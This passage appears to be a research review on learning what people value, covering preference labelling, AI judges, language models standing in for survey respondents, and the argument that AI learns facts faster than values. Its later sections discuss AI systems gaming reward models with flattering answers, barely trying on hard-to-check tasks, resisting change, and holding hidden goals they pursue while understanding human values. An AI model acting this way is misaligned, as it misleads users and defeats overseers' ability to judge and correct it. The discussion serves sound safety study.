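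People's reasons can show why they preferred one answer to another. When Ruth picked the short, firm draft, her choice didn't show which of the two qualities she wanted. If she had added "because it's short", the software would not have needed the second question. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI model could write a reason why one answer is better and a person could check it. This might help when answers are too complex for people to compare unaided, but Asghari and colleagues have not tested it, and a persuasive reason could also lead people to approve a bad answer.

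### Efficient learning from misleading answers

Active learning reduces the number of answers a developer needs, but it relies on a model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. If Ruth picks short drafts because she is tired after work, the software will still calculate a 93% probability after two clicks that she wants her letters short, and further questions of the same kind would raise that probability.

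When Oh and colleagues used a weak AI judge, their chatbots often won more than 90% of comparisons against the original model, but their accuracy on standard tests could fall by more than ten percentage points. This happened with both random and active selection, so choosing questions actively did not solve the problem.

Selecting questions can also make the answers harder to use for other purposes. A survey office that mainly interviews people whose answers are hard to predict can't simply average their life satisfaction to get a national figure. Zhao and Jun faced a related problem, because the formula behind their accuracy guarantee holds only if earlier answers don't influence which questions come next. Their algorithm therefore asks all the selected questions again at the end, which reduces the saving.

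To find out whether Ruth's preference for short letters serves her well, the company would have to ask people how their letters turned out and compare the answers of those who sent short letters with the answers of those who sent long ones.

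## Language models in place of human respondents

Choosing questions well reduces the number of human answers a developer has to buy. Having a language model supply the answers is cheaper still. Researchers use models this way in two roles. As a judge, a model reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one, replacing the labeller. As a synthetic respondent, it reads a description of a person and answers a survey question as that person would, replacing Ruth. Only Ruth can correct a synthetic respondent that gets her satisfaction wrong, whereas anyone can read the two letters a judge compared and object if it picked the worse one.

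### AI judges and written principles

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training on a model's judgements. Lambert traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In its first stage, a chatbot answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the chatbot to give the rewritten answer directly. In the second stage, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from those picks. Anthropic used AI judgements for harmlessness but relied on people to judge helpfulness.

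Written principles make the judge's standard easy to inspect and change. A company that wanted firmer letters could edit one sentence and run the judge again, whereas human labellers would need new instructions and time to redo the work. But the model still has to interpret "firm", and it relies on its training to do so rather than on what bus drivers or their managers mean by the word.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that judging a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human. The human figure was based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words. The estimates left out the cost of training labellers and setting up the AI judge.

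Those prices are now out of date. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), Dong, Hou and colleagues treat AI predictions as free when working out how to spend a labelling budget. Models are also fast. For a study described below, six models produced 563,406 survey answers in four days in September 2026, about four times the number of interviews Gallup completed in all of 2025.

Liu, Shi and Sun cite evidence that AI feedback matches human feedback for training models to summarise text and hold conversations. Combining the two is not always better than using human feedback alone. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on both won only 48% of comparisons with a model trained on human feedback alone.

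Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements have high noise and low bias. AI judgements tend to have low noise and high bias, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. If five labellers are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time and costs $3.35 in 2023 prices. An AI judge costs $0.06, but if it is right on 90% of pairs and always picks the longer answer on the rest, asking it five times still gives 90% accuracy. Some developers therefore send the hardest pairs to people and the rest to a model. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human judgements eventually.

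### Guessing life satisfaction in 64 countries

A synthetic respondent has a harder task, because the description it is given may leave out whatever makes the person happy or unhappy. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested this using World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2022. They picked 1,000 people at random from each of 64 countries and wrote a profile of each from up to 46 survey answers, on subjects such as health, income, religion and how free the person felt. Four models then predicted each person's life satisfaction from these profiles.

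GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 missed by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma 3, the least accurate, by 1.80. Linear regression missed by 1.37, but it had the advantage of learning from the satisfaction scores of 80% of the sample, while the language models saw none. Even so, Gemma did only about as well as guessing the average for everyone, which would miss by about 1.8 points if scores followed a bell curve with the survey's standard deviation of 2.28. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives one reason for this poor result, which is that Gemma's guesses averaged 6.0, a point below people's real average.

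The models also underestimated differences in life satisfaction between countries. After adjusting for income, health and other personal characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions for most countries were within 0.5 points of the United States, and LLaMA's were within 0.2.

Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest adjusted scores, but the models put them only slightly below average. Mexico, Colombia and Peru had some of the highest, but the models put them no higher than the United States, or even lower. GPT, LLaMA and Claude 3.5 Haiku made their largest errors in Ethiopia. GPT and LLaMA were most accurate in the Netherlands, and Claude in Malaysia. Gemma, whose predictions were too low on average, was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate in Mexico.

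But Iraq's position is doubtful. Powdthavee later noticed that many Iraqis in this survey had nearly identical scores for life satisfaction and income, which may be a fault in the data.

The models' errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which probably supply less of the training text. Income made more difference to satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere.

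The researchers tried to correct Claude's guesses by telling it that people in sub-Saharan Africa report lower satisfaction on average. Its guesses for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell, which closed part of the gap, but its guesses for countries elsewhere changed too. This correction also depends on surveys, because someone has to find out that Ethiopians are less satisfied before telling the model.

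In another experiment, the researchers gave the models fake research papers about imaginary habits. One paper might report that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied, and another that having a dinosaur companion made them less satisfied. For habits worded somewhere in between, three models' guesses changed gradually from one extreme to the other. The researchers conclude that models rely on similarity of wording. That may help explain why the models exaggerated the benefits of education, which people often write about as a mark of success. But a person who had read only the fake papers might guess the same way, so the experiment doesn't establish what went wrong in Ethiopia.

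### Six newer models and the missing unhappy people

In September 2026, Powdthavee repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*. People had placed their household on a ten-step ladder of incomes in their country. The table shows how much satisfaction rose with each step, and the average standard deviation of satisfaction among people on the same step.

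| Source | Points of satisfaction per income step | Standard deviation on the same step | Spread understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.17 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 | 56% |

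All six models reproduced the link between income and satisfaction but slightly overstated it, whereas the 2025 study found that models understated the effect of income. The two results can both be right, because the 2025 study compared people who were alike in health, education and other respects, while the slopes in the table hold nothing else constant. Richer people also tend to be healthier and better educated, so a model that exaggerates those advantages could overstate the overall link with income while understating the effect of income itself.

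The model's narrow spread is a more serious problem because it hides the people who are worst off. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults whose satisfaction averages 7 and follows a bell curve. About 5,300 of them would answer 3 or less with the real standard deviation of 2.17, but only about 11 would with Qwen's 0.95. A mayor who relied on the model would get the average right but wrongly conclude that almost nobody was miserable.

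Real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly. Powdthavee's main finding is that the models' guesses varied more in roughly the same groups where people's answers did. People with low incomes differ more in satisfaction than people with higher incomes, and all six models reproduced this pattern. On the lowest income step, the standard deviation was about 3.1 for people's answers and about 1.4 for Claude's guesses, each roughly one and a half times the average for its source. The models could therefore help a government decide where to look for people in difficulty, but they often gave the wrong share of very low scores.

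Some loss of spread is unavoidable because Powdthavee asked each model for the answer the person would most likely give, and best guesses vary less than real answers. If the guesses are as accurate as possible and explain a share R² of the variation, their standard deviation is √R² times that of the real answers. With an R² of 0.3, this is 55%, so the guesses would understate the spread by 45%. Powdthavee found that regression also compressed the spread. The low figures in the table are therefore weak evidence that the models misunderstand unhappiness, though they do give a strong reason not to treat a collection of best guesses as a population.

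### Predicting the question but not the person

A developer could restore the spread by adding random numbers to the guesses, but this would not reveal who is unhappy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests how well models distinguish one person from another. Suppose people rate their friendships 8 on average and their commutes 4. A model that gives those two numbers for everybody will look accurate because most people prefer their friends to their commute, even though it has learned nothing about how individuals differ.

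Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question before comparing models with people. Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation. On the usual measures of accuracy, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets.

People's inconsistency explains only part of this. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between people was stable. The model explained 5.3%. Most of the stable part was specific to a person and a question, as when someone dislikes coriander more than their other tastes would suggest. Asking someone the same question once before recovered 58% of this specific part, while the model, which had a long record of the person's other answers, recovered about 10%.

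Longer descriptions helped a little. In another dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the differences between people with no description, 2.2% with basic facts such as age and sex, and 4.4% with the full record. Training models further on human answers made them worse at explaining differences between people. One such model's guesses varied 93% as much as human answers, up from 63% before the training, but captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person.

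These results cast doubt on some well-known successes. Ahn and colleagues describe a study that built AI agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That figure is based on whole answers, including whatever most people have in common. Of 52 studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only whether models got average answers right.

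Other tests had similar results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave two models profiles of 14,000 real Europeans and compared the models' answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the people's own answers. The people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the models' along about five, as if the models applied a simple rule to a few facts about each person. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored 37 models on how well they preserved the relationships between answers in a real survey. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a standard statistical method with no language model and 0.89 for real answers.

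### Adding back the average error

Researchers can still use biased guesses if they measure the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, averages a model's predictions for many people and adds the average error found in a small human sample. In the notation of Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, simplified slightly, the estimate is:

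estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the model's prediction from a profile. The first sum covers N people whom nobody has interviewed, and the second covers n people who gave a real answer, y.

Suppose a statistical office has profiles of 100,000 people, and the model's predictions for them average 7.2. The office interviews another 1,000 people at random, and their answers average 6.8. The model's predictions for those 1,000 average 7.1, which is 0.3 too high. The corrected estimate is 7.2 − 0.3, or 6.9. This is slightly higher than the interview average because the predictions indicate that the sample happened to include slightly too many dissatisfied people.

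The method works however biased the model is, because the average answer always equals the average prediction plus the average error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate:

variance = σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n

The spread of the predictions is σ_f and the spread of their errors is σ_e. Predictions take little compute, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term is the variance of an ordinary survey of n people, with the spread of the model's errors in place of the spread of the answers.

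That helps only if the errors vary less than the answers do. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 2.2, predictions have one of 1.6, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The errors then have a variance of 2.2² + 1.6² − 2 × 0.3 × 2.2 × 1.6, or 5.3, compared with 4.8 for the answers. The office would have done better to ignore the model, because using it makes the estimate from 1,000 interviews only as precise as one from about 915 interviews without it.

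*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. For a poor model, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain survey average. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that, with large samples, this version is never less precise than using the human answers alone. When N is very large, the best weight gives:

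variance = σ_y² × (1 − R²)/n

In this formula, σ_y is the spread of people's answers and R² is the share of their variation that the predictions explain. Combining n human interviews with the predictions therefore gives an estimate as precise as n/(1 − R²) interviews would give alone.

| Share of variation explained | What 1,000 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 1.8% (Ahn and colleagues' lowest result) | 1,020 |
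| 10.8% (their highest) | 1,120 |
| 30% | 1,430 |
| 59% | 2,440 |
| 90% | 10,000 |

The best models of life satisfaction that Oparina and colleagues built explain about 30% of the variation. With an unlimited number of profiles, predictions that accurate would make 1,000 interviews worth only 1,430. With 10,000 profiles, they would be worth 1,375. Even a model that predicted everyone's usual satisfaction perfectly would explain only 59% of the variation, on the lowest estimate of reliability, and make 1,000 interviews worth 2,440.

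A survey office could find a 30% saving worthwhile, since at $100 an interview it could spend $70,000 instead of $100,000 for the same precision. But the models in both life-satisfaction studies used profiles built from dozens of survey answers, which an office doesn't have for people it hasn't interviewed. It might have census records, with facts such as age, work and marital status. In Oparina and colleagues' study, such standard facts explained 10% to 14% of the variation, which would give 1,000 interviews the precision of about 1,110 to 1,160.

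The language model may also be unnecessary. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple regression the same records as the language model, along with other people's answers to each question. The regression explained two to three times as much of the variation between people. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also found that models trained directly on survey answers predicted individuals' answers best. An office that has to interview people anyway could use some of their answers to train a regression and the rest to correct its predictions.

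The correction works only if the people interviewed represent the population. If unhappy people refuse to take part, the corrected average will still be too high. Interviews in the United States can't correct a model's errors in Ethiopia. The method is least helpful for finding the worst off. If the model almost never predicts a score of 3 or less, its predictions explain almost none of the variation in who gives such scores. The corrected figure would be right on average, but nearly all the information would come from the interviews.

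### Dividing a budget

Dong and colleagues studied what mix of two kinds of human input to buy. Two AI models each estimate some quantity for free. A person can say which estimate is closer to the truth, for a price of 1, or provide the true value, for a higher price, ρ. The researchers proved that some true values are necessary if true values contain information that comparisons lack. In that case, the variance of the final estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero, however many comparisons are bought. For example, estimates of 7.5 and 8 might both be far too high, and a person who can only choose between them can't report that.

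Their second result is that, under simplified conditions, the best plan includes some comparisons if a true value's cost relative to a comparison (ρ) is greater than its relative informativeness. For example, if a true value is four times as informative as a comparison, a developer should buy some comparisons whenever a true value costs more than four times as much.

The researchers tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". They assumed that a true value costs 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. The method gave narrower margins of error than spending the whole budget on true values, and the margins were still about as reliable as they should be. However, the researchers simulated the comparisons by using the human ratings to work out which AI estimate was closer, so every comparison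 was correct. Real people would make mistakes, which would make each comparison less informative.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method spreads a budget across AI models at different prices, relying mainly on cheap models when money is short and adding expensive ones as the budget grows. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a method that allocates more human answers to the survey questions where corrected predictions are likely to remain least precise. The method identifies these questions using past surveys, so the office doesn't need a pilot study.

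In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine the correction with active learning by asking for human answers most often where they expect large errors. A plain average of those answers would be biased towards people who are hard to predict, so the researchers divide each person's correction by the chance that the person would be asked. If night drivers have a 50% chance of an interview and day drivers 10%, each night driver's correction counts twice and each day driver's ten times. In their tests, which did not include wellbeing surveys, the savings varied with the models' prices and error patterns.

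### Where synthetic respondents could help

Supporters of synthetic respondents mostly recommend them for early stages of research. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that researchers can already use them for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may follow as models improve. A poor guess does little harm in such early work, because the researcher will go on to ask people. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is more ambitious, suggesting that models trained on so much human writing may reveal how people weigh income, a long life and working conditions against one another.

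Critics accept some of these uses. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who reject synthetic answers as a substitute for people's own reports, think models could suggest hypotheses or flag odd results between surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) favors combining synthetic answers with human ones, but warns that uncorrected synthetic answers can't support conclusions about a population. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about experiments. Combining the two kinds of data with statistical correction can give more precise results for less money than using human participants alone, if the correction's assumptions hold.

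How well a model can stand in for a person also depends on the subject of the question. On ten questions about support for policies, Ahn and colleagues' model captured about a quarter of what was stable and specific to each person. On 29 other questions it captured less than 1%, although people's answers were almost as stable. Synthetic respondents might therefore be of some use to a political campaign, but wellbeing researchers have less reason to trust them.

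None of these methods can measure changes in how people feel after the model's data ends. The tests on life satisfaction don't address this limit, because they used answers from 2017 to 2022, and the newer models may have been trained on published results of the same survey. If satisfaction fell next month among people whose jobs, health and incomes stayed the same, their profiles would not change, and neither would the model's predictions. A model with access to the news might predict lower satisfaction, but it would be forecasting from how people reacted to earlier events.

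Prediction-powered inference would detect the fall, because its correction comes from new interviews. Without predictions, reliably detecting a fall of 0.1 points takes about 7,600 interviews in each of two surveys. With predictions that explained 30% of the variation, it would still take about 5,300 in each.

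## The argument that AI will learn facts more easily than values

A company with a weather model can compare each forecast with the weather a few days later. A company with a chatbot can't compare its advice to Tom with how his life turned out, unless it finds him months later and asks. Some writers on AI safety expect this difference to matter more as AI systems improve. Their reasoning has four steps:

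1. AI systems improve most where they get plenty of corrective feedback, meaning information that shows when they were wrong.
2. The physical world supplies such feedback cheaply.
3. Feedback on what is good for people comes only through human judgements, which are scarce and noisy.
4. AI systems will therefore become competent at changing the world faster than they learn what makes people's lives go well.

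### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

These steps draw on two older arguments. One appears in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons why Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". If a model predicts that a hurricane will turn north but it turns west, the error is measurable, and training can reduce it.

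A wrong goal produces no such error. A system whose goal is to flatter people can forecast hurricanes as well as one whose goal is to help them, so no amount of weather data would correct the first system's goal. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes. Human intelligence took people to the Moon, but people also invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes. He concludes that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

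The other argument comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he contrasts goals that are easy to measure with similar goals that are hard to measure. For example, raising people's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live good lives. He also contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, reducing reported crime with preventing crime, making someone feel less uncertain with teaching them something, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing real control over resources.

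A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages on people like him and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, trial and error is much less useful, because nobody can measure which messages helped. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we pursue goals we can measure and goals we can't, since it can search through far more strategies than people can. A police force that relied on machine learning might eventually reduce complaints by hiding its failures.

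Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, lists five obstacles that may keep people from noticing such failures and choosing better measures. Organisations that give up a profitable system may lose out to those that keep it, and the people who benefit may lobby against regulation. The harm may be ambiguous while most people are getting richer. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves may resist changes. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah questioned one of Clarke's examples, biased software that predicts crime. Shah argued that if the software lowered crime and costs, people might on reflection prefer it to the biased human decisions it replaced. Clarke agreed that pursuing an easily measured goal is sometimes the better choice.

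Neither older argument depends on AI systems being ignorant about wellbeing. Yudkowsky expects a very capable system to know what people want and to pursue something else. Christiano's distinction also does not correspond to the one between physical facts and feelings, because a burglary is a physical event that the police may never hear about.

### Hurricanes and the Riemann hypothesis

Hurricane forecasting illustrates how AI can benefit from plentiful feedback. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks the model among its best tools.

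If a forecaster issues a new prediction every six hours for a storm that lasts ten days, she can compare 40 predictions with the storm's recorded path. She doesn't have to ask anyone anything, and instruments would have tracked the storm anyway. Developers can also train a model on storms from past decades, because the physics has not changed.

But many physical questions lack this kind of feedback. An engineer can't wait a century to find out whether a new concrete will last that long. A wristband can't directly sense fat in the blood, so SensorFM predicted it less accurately than it predicted depression scores. Feedback on physical questions is easy to get only when instruments can detect the result and it comes soon enough to be useful.

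Feedback can also be easy to get without an instrument. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from accepted rules. A person reading one line a second nonstop would need more than six months to finish. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

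Lean's check was possible because mathematicians can state exactly what the hypothesis means. Nobody can write "Ruth's life is going well" in a form a computer could check the same way. How easily an AI system can get feedback therefore depends less on whether a question is about the physical world than on whether someone can define success precisely and test for it quickly.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the claim that systems improve most where feedback is plentiful.

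Skills learned in one subject can still help in another. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, points out that general ability helps with almost any training task. If developers meant to train a model on weather data but used Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be worse at weather than they had hoped but would still have learned something. A system that gets better at reasoning by proving theorems may also get better at reasoning about Ruth. So a system that gets little feedback on wellbeing won't necessarily know little about it.

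### Every sensor reading and no answers

Suppose an AI system receives every reading from every instrument on Earth, but no reports from people about how they feel or what they want. Microphones would pick up such reports, for example when someone tells a friend about their day, so software removes all speech and writing before the system receives the data.

The system could learn a lot about the conditions in which people live. It would detect who was hungry, ill or short of sleep, and it could predict who was likely to die young. It would learn that people pull their hands away from fire and keep returning to the same few homes and companions. It would also learn that a racing pulse and sweating skin occur both in people running from danger and in people on fairground rides.

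Working out which of these states are good for people would be much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if nothing is known about how people make decisions, any behaviour is compatible with a set of goals and with its exact opposite. The programmers could tell the system to assume that people usually avoid what is bad for them. That would explain the hands and the fire, but it would mislead the system about Tom, who avoids ringing his brother. The assumption would also be a human judgement, which the experiment was supposed to exclude.

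What the system lacks depends on what wellbeing is. If hedonists are right, it lacks information about which bodily and mental states are pleasant. If desire theorists are right, it can record whether Ruth gets later shifts but has to infer that she wanted them. If objective list theorists are right, it can measure one likely item, health, very well, but it can't learn from any of its readings that health belongs on the list.

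Better instruments would not fill these gaps. Yudkowsky argues that no test applied to a webcam's picture could guarantee that all is well outside the frame. Cameras could show smiling faces because people were happy, because someone had forced them to smile, or because someone had tampered with the cameras.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a description of an ideal version of this experiment, a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return what people truly value. According to the quoted passage, as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for producing such a function.

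### What text already contains

During pretraining, existing chatbots learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their hopes, quarrels and regrets. This is the main objection to the claim that feedback about wellbeing comes only through scarce judgements.

Yudkowsky used a story about a genie to show how hard it is to specify a goal. A man wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he wishes for her to be further from its centre. The genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. The man also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but he didn't say so, and a list of everything people care about would be very long.

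Barnett argues that language models have made this problem easier than MIRI's researchers expected. GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. It was also about as reliable as an ordinary person at judging whether an outcome was good. Developers could therefore ask a model to score outcomes instead of writing out a list of human values. Barnett claims only that GPT-4 can state those values in a form people can inspect and use, not that it cares about them.

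Beren Millidge goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks models learn values from text with almost no extra training, because people love to discuss them. As evidence, he points out that a reward model is often only a small addition to a large language model. He also argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and most adults find it easier to criticise than to achieve things. A system that is unsure about an outcome can also be cautious and assume it is bad, but caution alone won't help it carry out a difficult plan.

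The comparison with proofs is weaker for advice. Someone checking a proof can see every step, but someone judging Tom's chatbot has to predict how its advice will affect him over several months. People can also know what they want without knowing what would be good for them, as young children often do.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asked whether a powerful system trained only to predict its data would learn human values, and whether further training would then lead it to act on them. He estimated about a 10% chance of getting aligned AI this way without any special effort.

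A few labels might be enough if they only have to identify a concept the model already learned in pretraining. Suppose the model has learned a million concepts, one of which is "good for the user". Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits of information. OpenAI's contractors provided about 0.36 bits per judgement, so about 56 perfectly chosen comparisons could identify the right one.

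But this assumes that the labellers' errors are random. Suppose the model also has the concept "what labellers approve of", which matches "good for the user" on 95% of comparisons. On the other 5%, labellers tend to prefer a flattering answer that is worse for the user. If they follow their own taste 84% of the time, 100 random comparisons will typically favour the approval concept by more than 200 to 1. Further labels of the same kind would favour the wrong concept even more strongly. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the best explanation of people's ratings is one that also predicts their systematic mistakes.

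Models also learn more from text about people in general than about individuals. They can learn that people want their mothers carried safely out of fires. But the models that Ahn and colleagues tested captured little of how one person's answers differ from another's. General knowledge may be enough for designing a fire service, though it helps much less in finding out which of Ruth's colleagues are miserable.

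### Knowing what people value and aiming at it

Someone can understand what people want without caring whether they get it. A successful con artist, for example, uses that understanding against his victims. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his reply to Barnett, where he said he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system itself prefers.

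The Goodfire essay explains why training might correct errors of knowledge but leave bad goals in place. Suppose a model learns a false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it later uses that rule to design a bridge, its simulation of the bridge in a storm goes wrong. The model can trace the mistake to the rule and stop using it, because it needs correct answers to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

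Suppose flawed ratings have trained a model both to be kind and to make people depend on it. If the model detects the second tendency, there will be no failed simulation to show that something is wrong. It will judge the tendency by its current values, which already include making people depend on it. It might drop that value or, just as easily, drop kindness instead.

Critics reply that developers choose the training signal, so they can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise false statements. If half of a model's training examples reward honesty, the model will be under as much pressure to be honest as to be accurate. As the model improves, developers can also correct subtler faults. The reply is strong for situations that developers can foresee and judge. It is weaker when a model acts in new situations or produces work that nobody can evaluate, because a factual error will still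 show up when, for example, a bridge fails, but a bad motive may stay hidden.

Barnett and his critics also disagree about how much it helps to have a model that can state human values. One critic argued that a program could already dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and that this would not do much to solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and assess every one of the system's decisions.

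If an AI system harms people because it doesn't know what is good for them, more surveys and better labels should help. But if it knows and has a different goal, it could use those surveys to pursue that goal more effectively. Defending the four-step argument with Yudkowsky's reply therefore replaces a claim about scarce data with a claim about how training shapes goals.

### Optimising a reward model too far

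Unlike a weather model, which can't influence the hurricane it predicts, a chatbot can improve its score by influencing its judges or by exploiting mistakes in the reward model that stands in for them. Millidge accepts that this is a risk, especially if a powerful chatbot trains against a much weaker reward model with nothing to restrain it.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then used various amounts of optimisation to find answers that scored highly on the smaller models. As optimisation increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

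When the researchers generated many answers and picked the best, the large model's score closely followed a simple formula:

score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the chatbot would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The researchers estimated α and β from their results. The score peaks when d is α/(2β), and beyond α/β the answers are worse than they would be without the reward model.

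More preference data and bigger reward models generally raised the large model's score. With very little data, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. But more data did not make unlimited optimisation safe.

As a simplified example, suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its top score to rare trick answers, such as flattering replies that are only as helpful as the average answer. The company generates several answers to each request and sends the one with the highest score. The table shows the average quality of the answers sent, in standard deviations above the chatbot's usual level.

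| Answers to choose from | 1 in 1,000 is a trick | 1 in 10,000 is a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Choosing from more answers improves quality at first. Eventually, at least one of the answers is almost certain to be a trick, and the reward model will pick it. If training the reward model on new labels lets it detect nine tricks out of ten, the company moves from the middle column to the right-hand one. Quality then reaches a higher peak, with more answers to choose from, but still falls after it.

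The remaining tricks are also harder to find. If one answer in 1,000 were a trick, about 20 of 10,000 random comparisons would include one, but only about two would if the rate were one in 10,000. Comparing answers that already scored highly would reveal tricks much faster, which is another reason to keep collecting judgements as a chatbot changes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested one model against another, so they did not measure how quickly real people's opinions would diverge from a reward model's scores. Later experiments have had mixed results. Oh and colleagues trained chatbots with a weak AI judge and found that they could score well with the judge while doing worse on standard tests. But when Sharma and colleagues' reward model had more answers to choose from, the share of disempowering answers among those it selected barely changed. Over-optimisation therefore depends on the judge's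 weaknesses and on how strongly the chatbot's training exploits them.

### Training on one value at a time

Scarce feedback would teach a model more if training it on one value also taught it related ones. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested whether such effects are predictable. They took 66 values, such as not telling white lies, from the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four language models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and measured how the training affected all 66.

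The researchers trained the model with two methods, one using 4,000 preference judgements in which the chosen answer fitted the value better, and the other using example answers for the model to imitate. To test the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted, and an AI judge scored how well the model's action fitted each value.

The effect on a value is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. Suppose a model acts honestly 60% of the time, and training it to be patient raises this to 70%. It has gained 10 of the 40 points available, so the effect is 0.25. If honesty instead falls to 45%, it has lost 15 of its 60 points, and the effect is −0.25.

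Liu and colleagues first tried to predict these effects from how similar the written descriptions of two values were. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. They predicted the effects better by comparing patterns of activity inside the model when it gave answers that supported or opposed each value. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45. The maximum is about 0.89 for any measure that treats the effect of value A on value B as equal to the effect of B on A.

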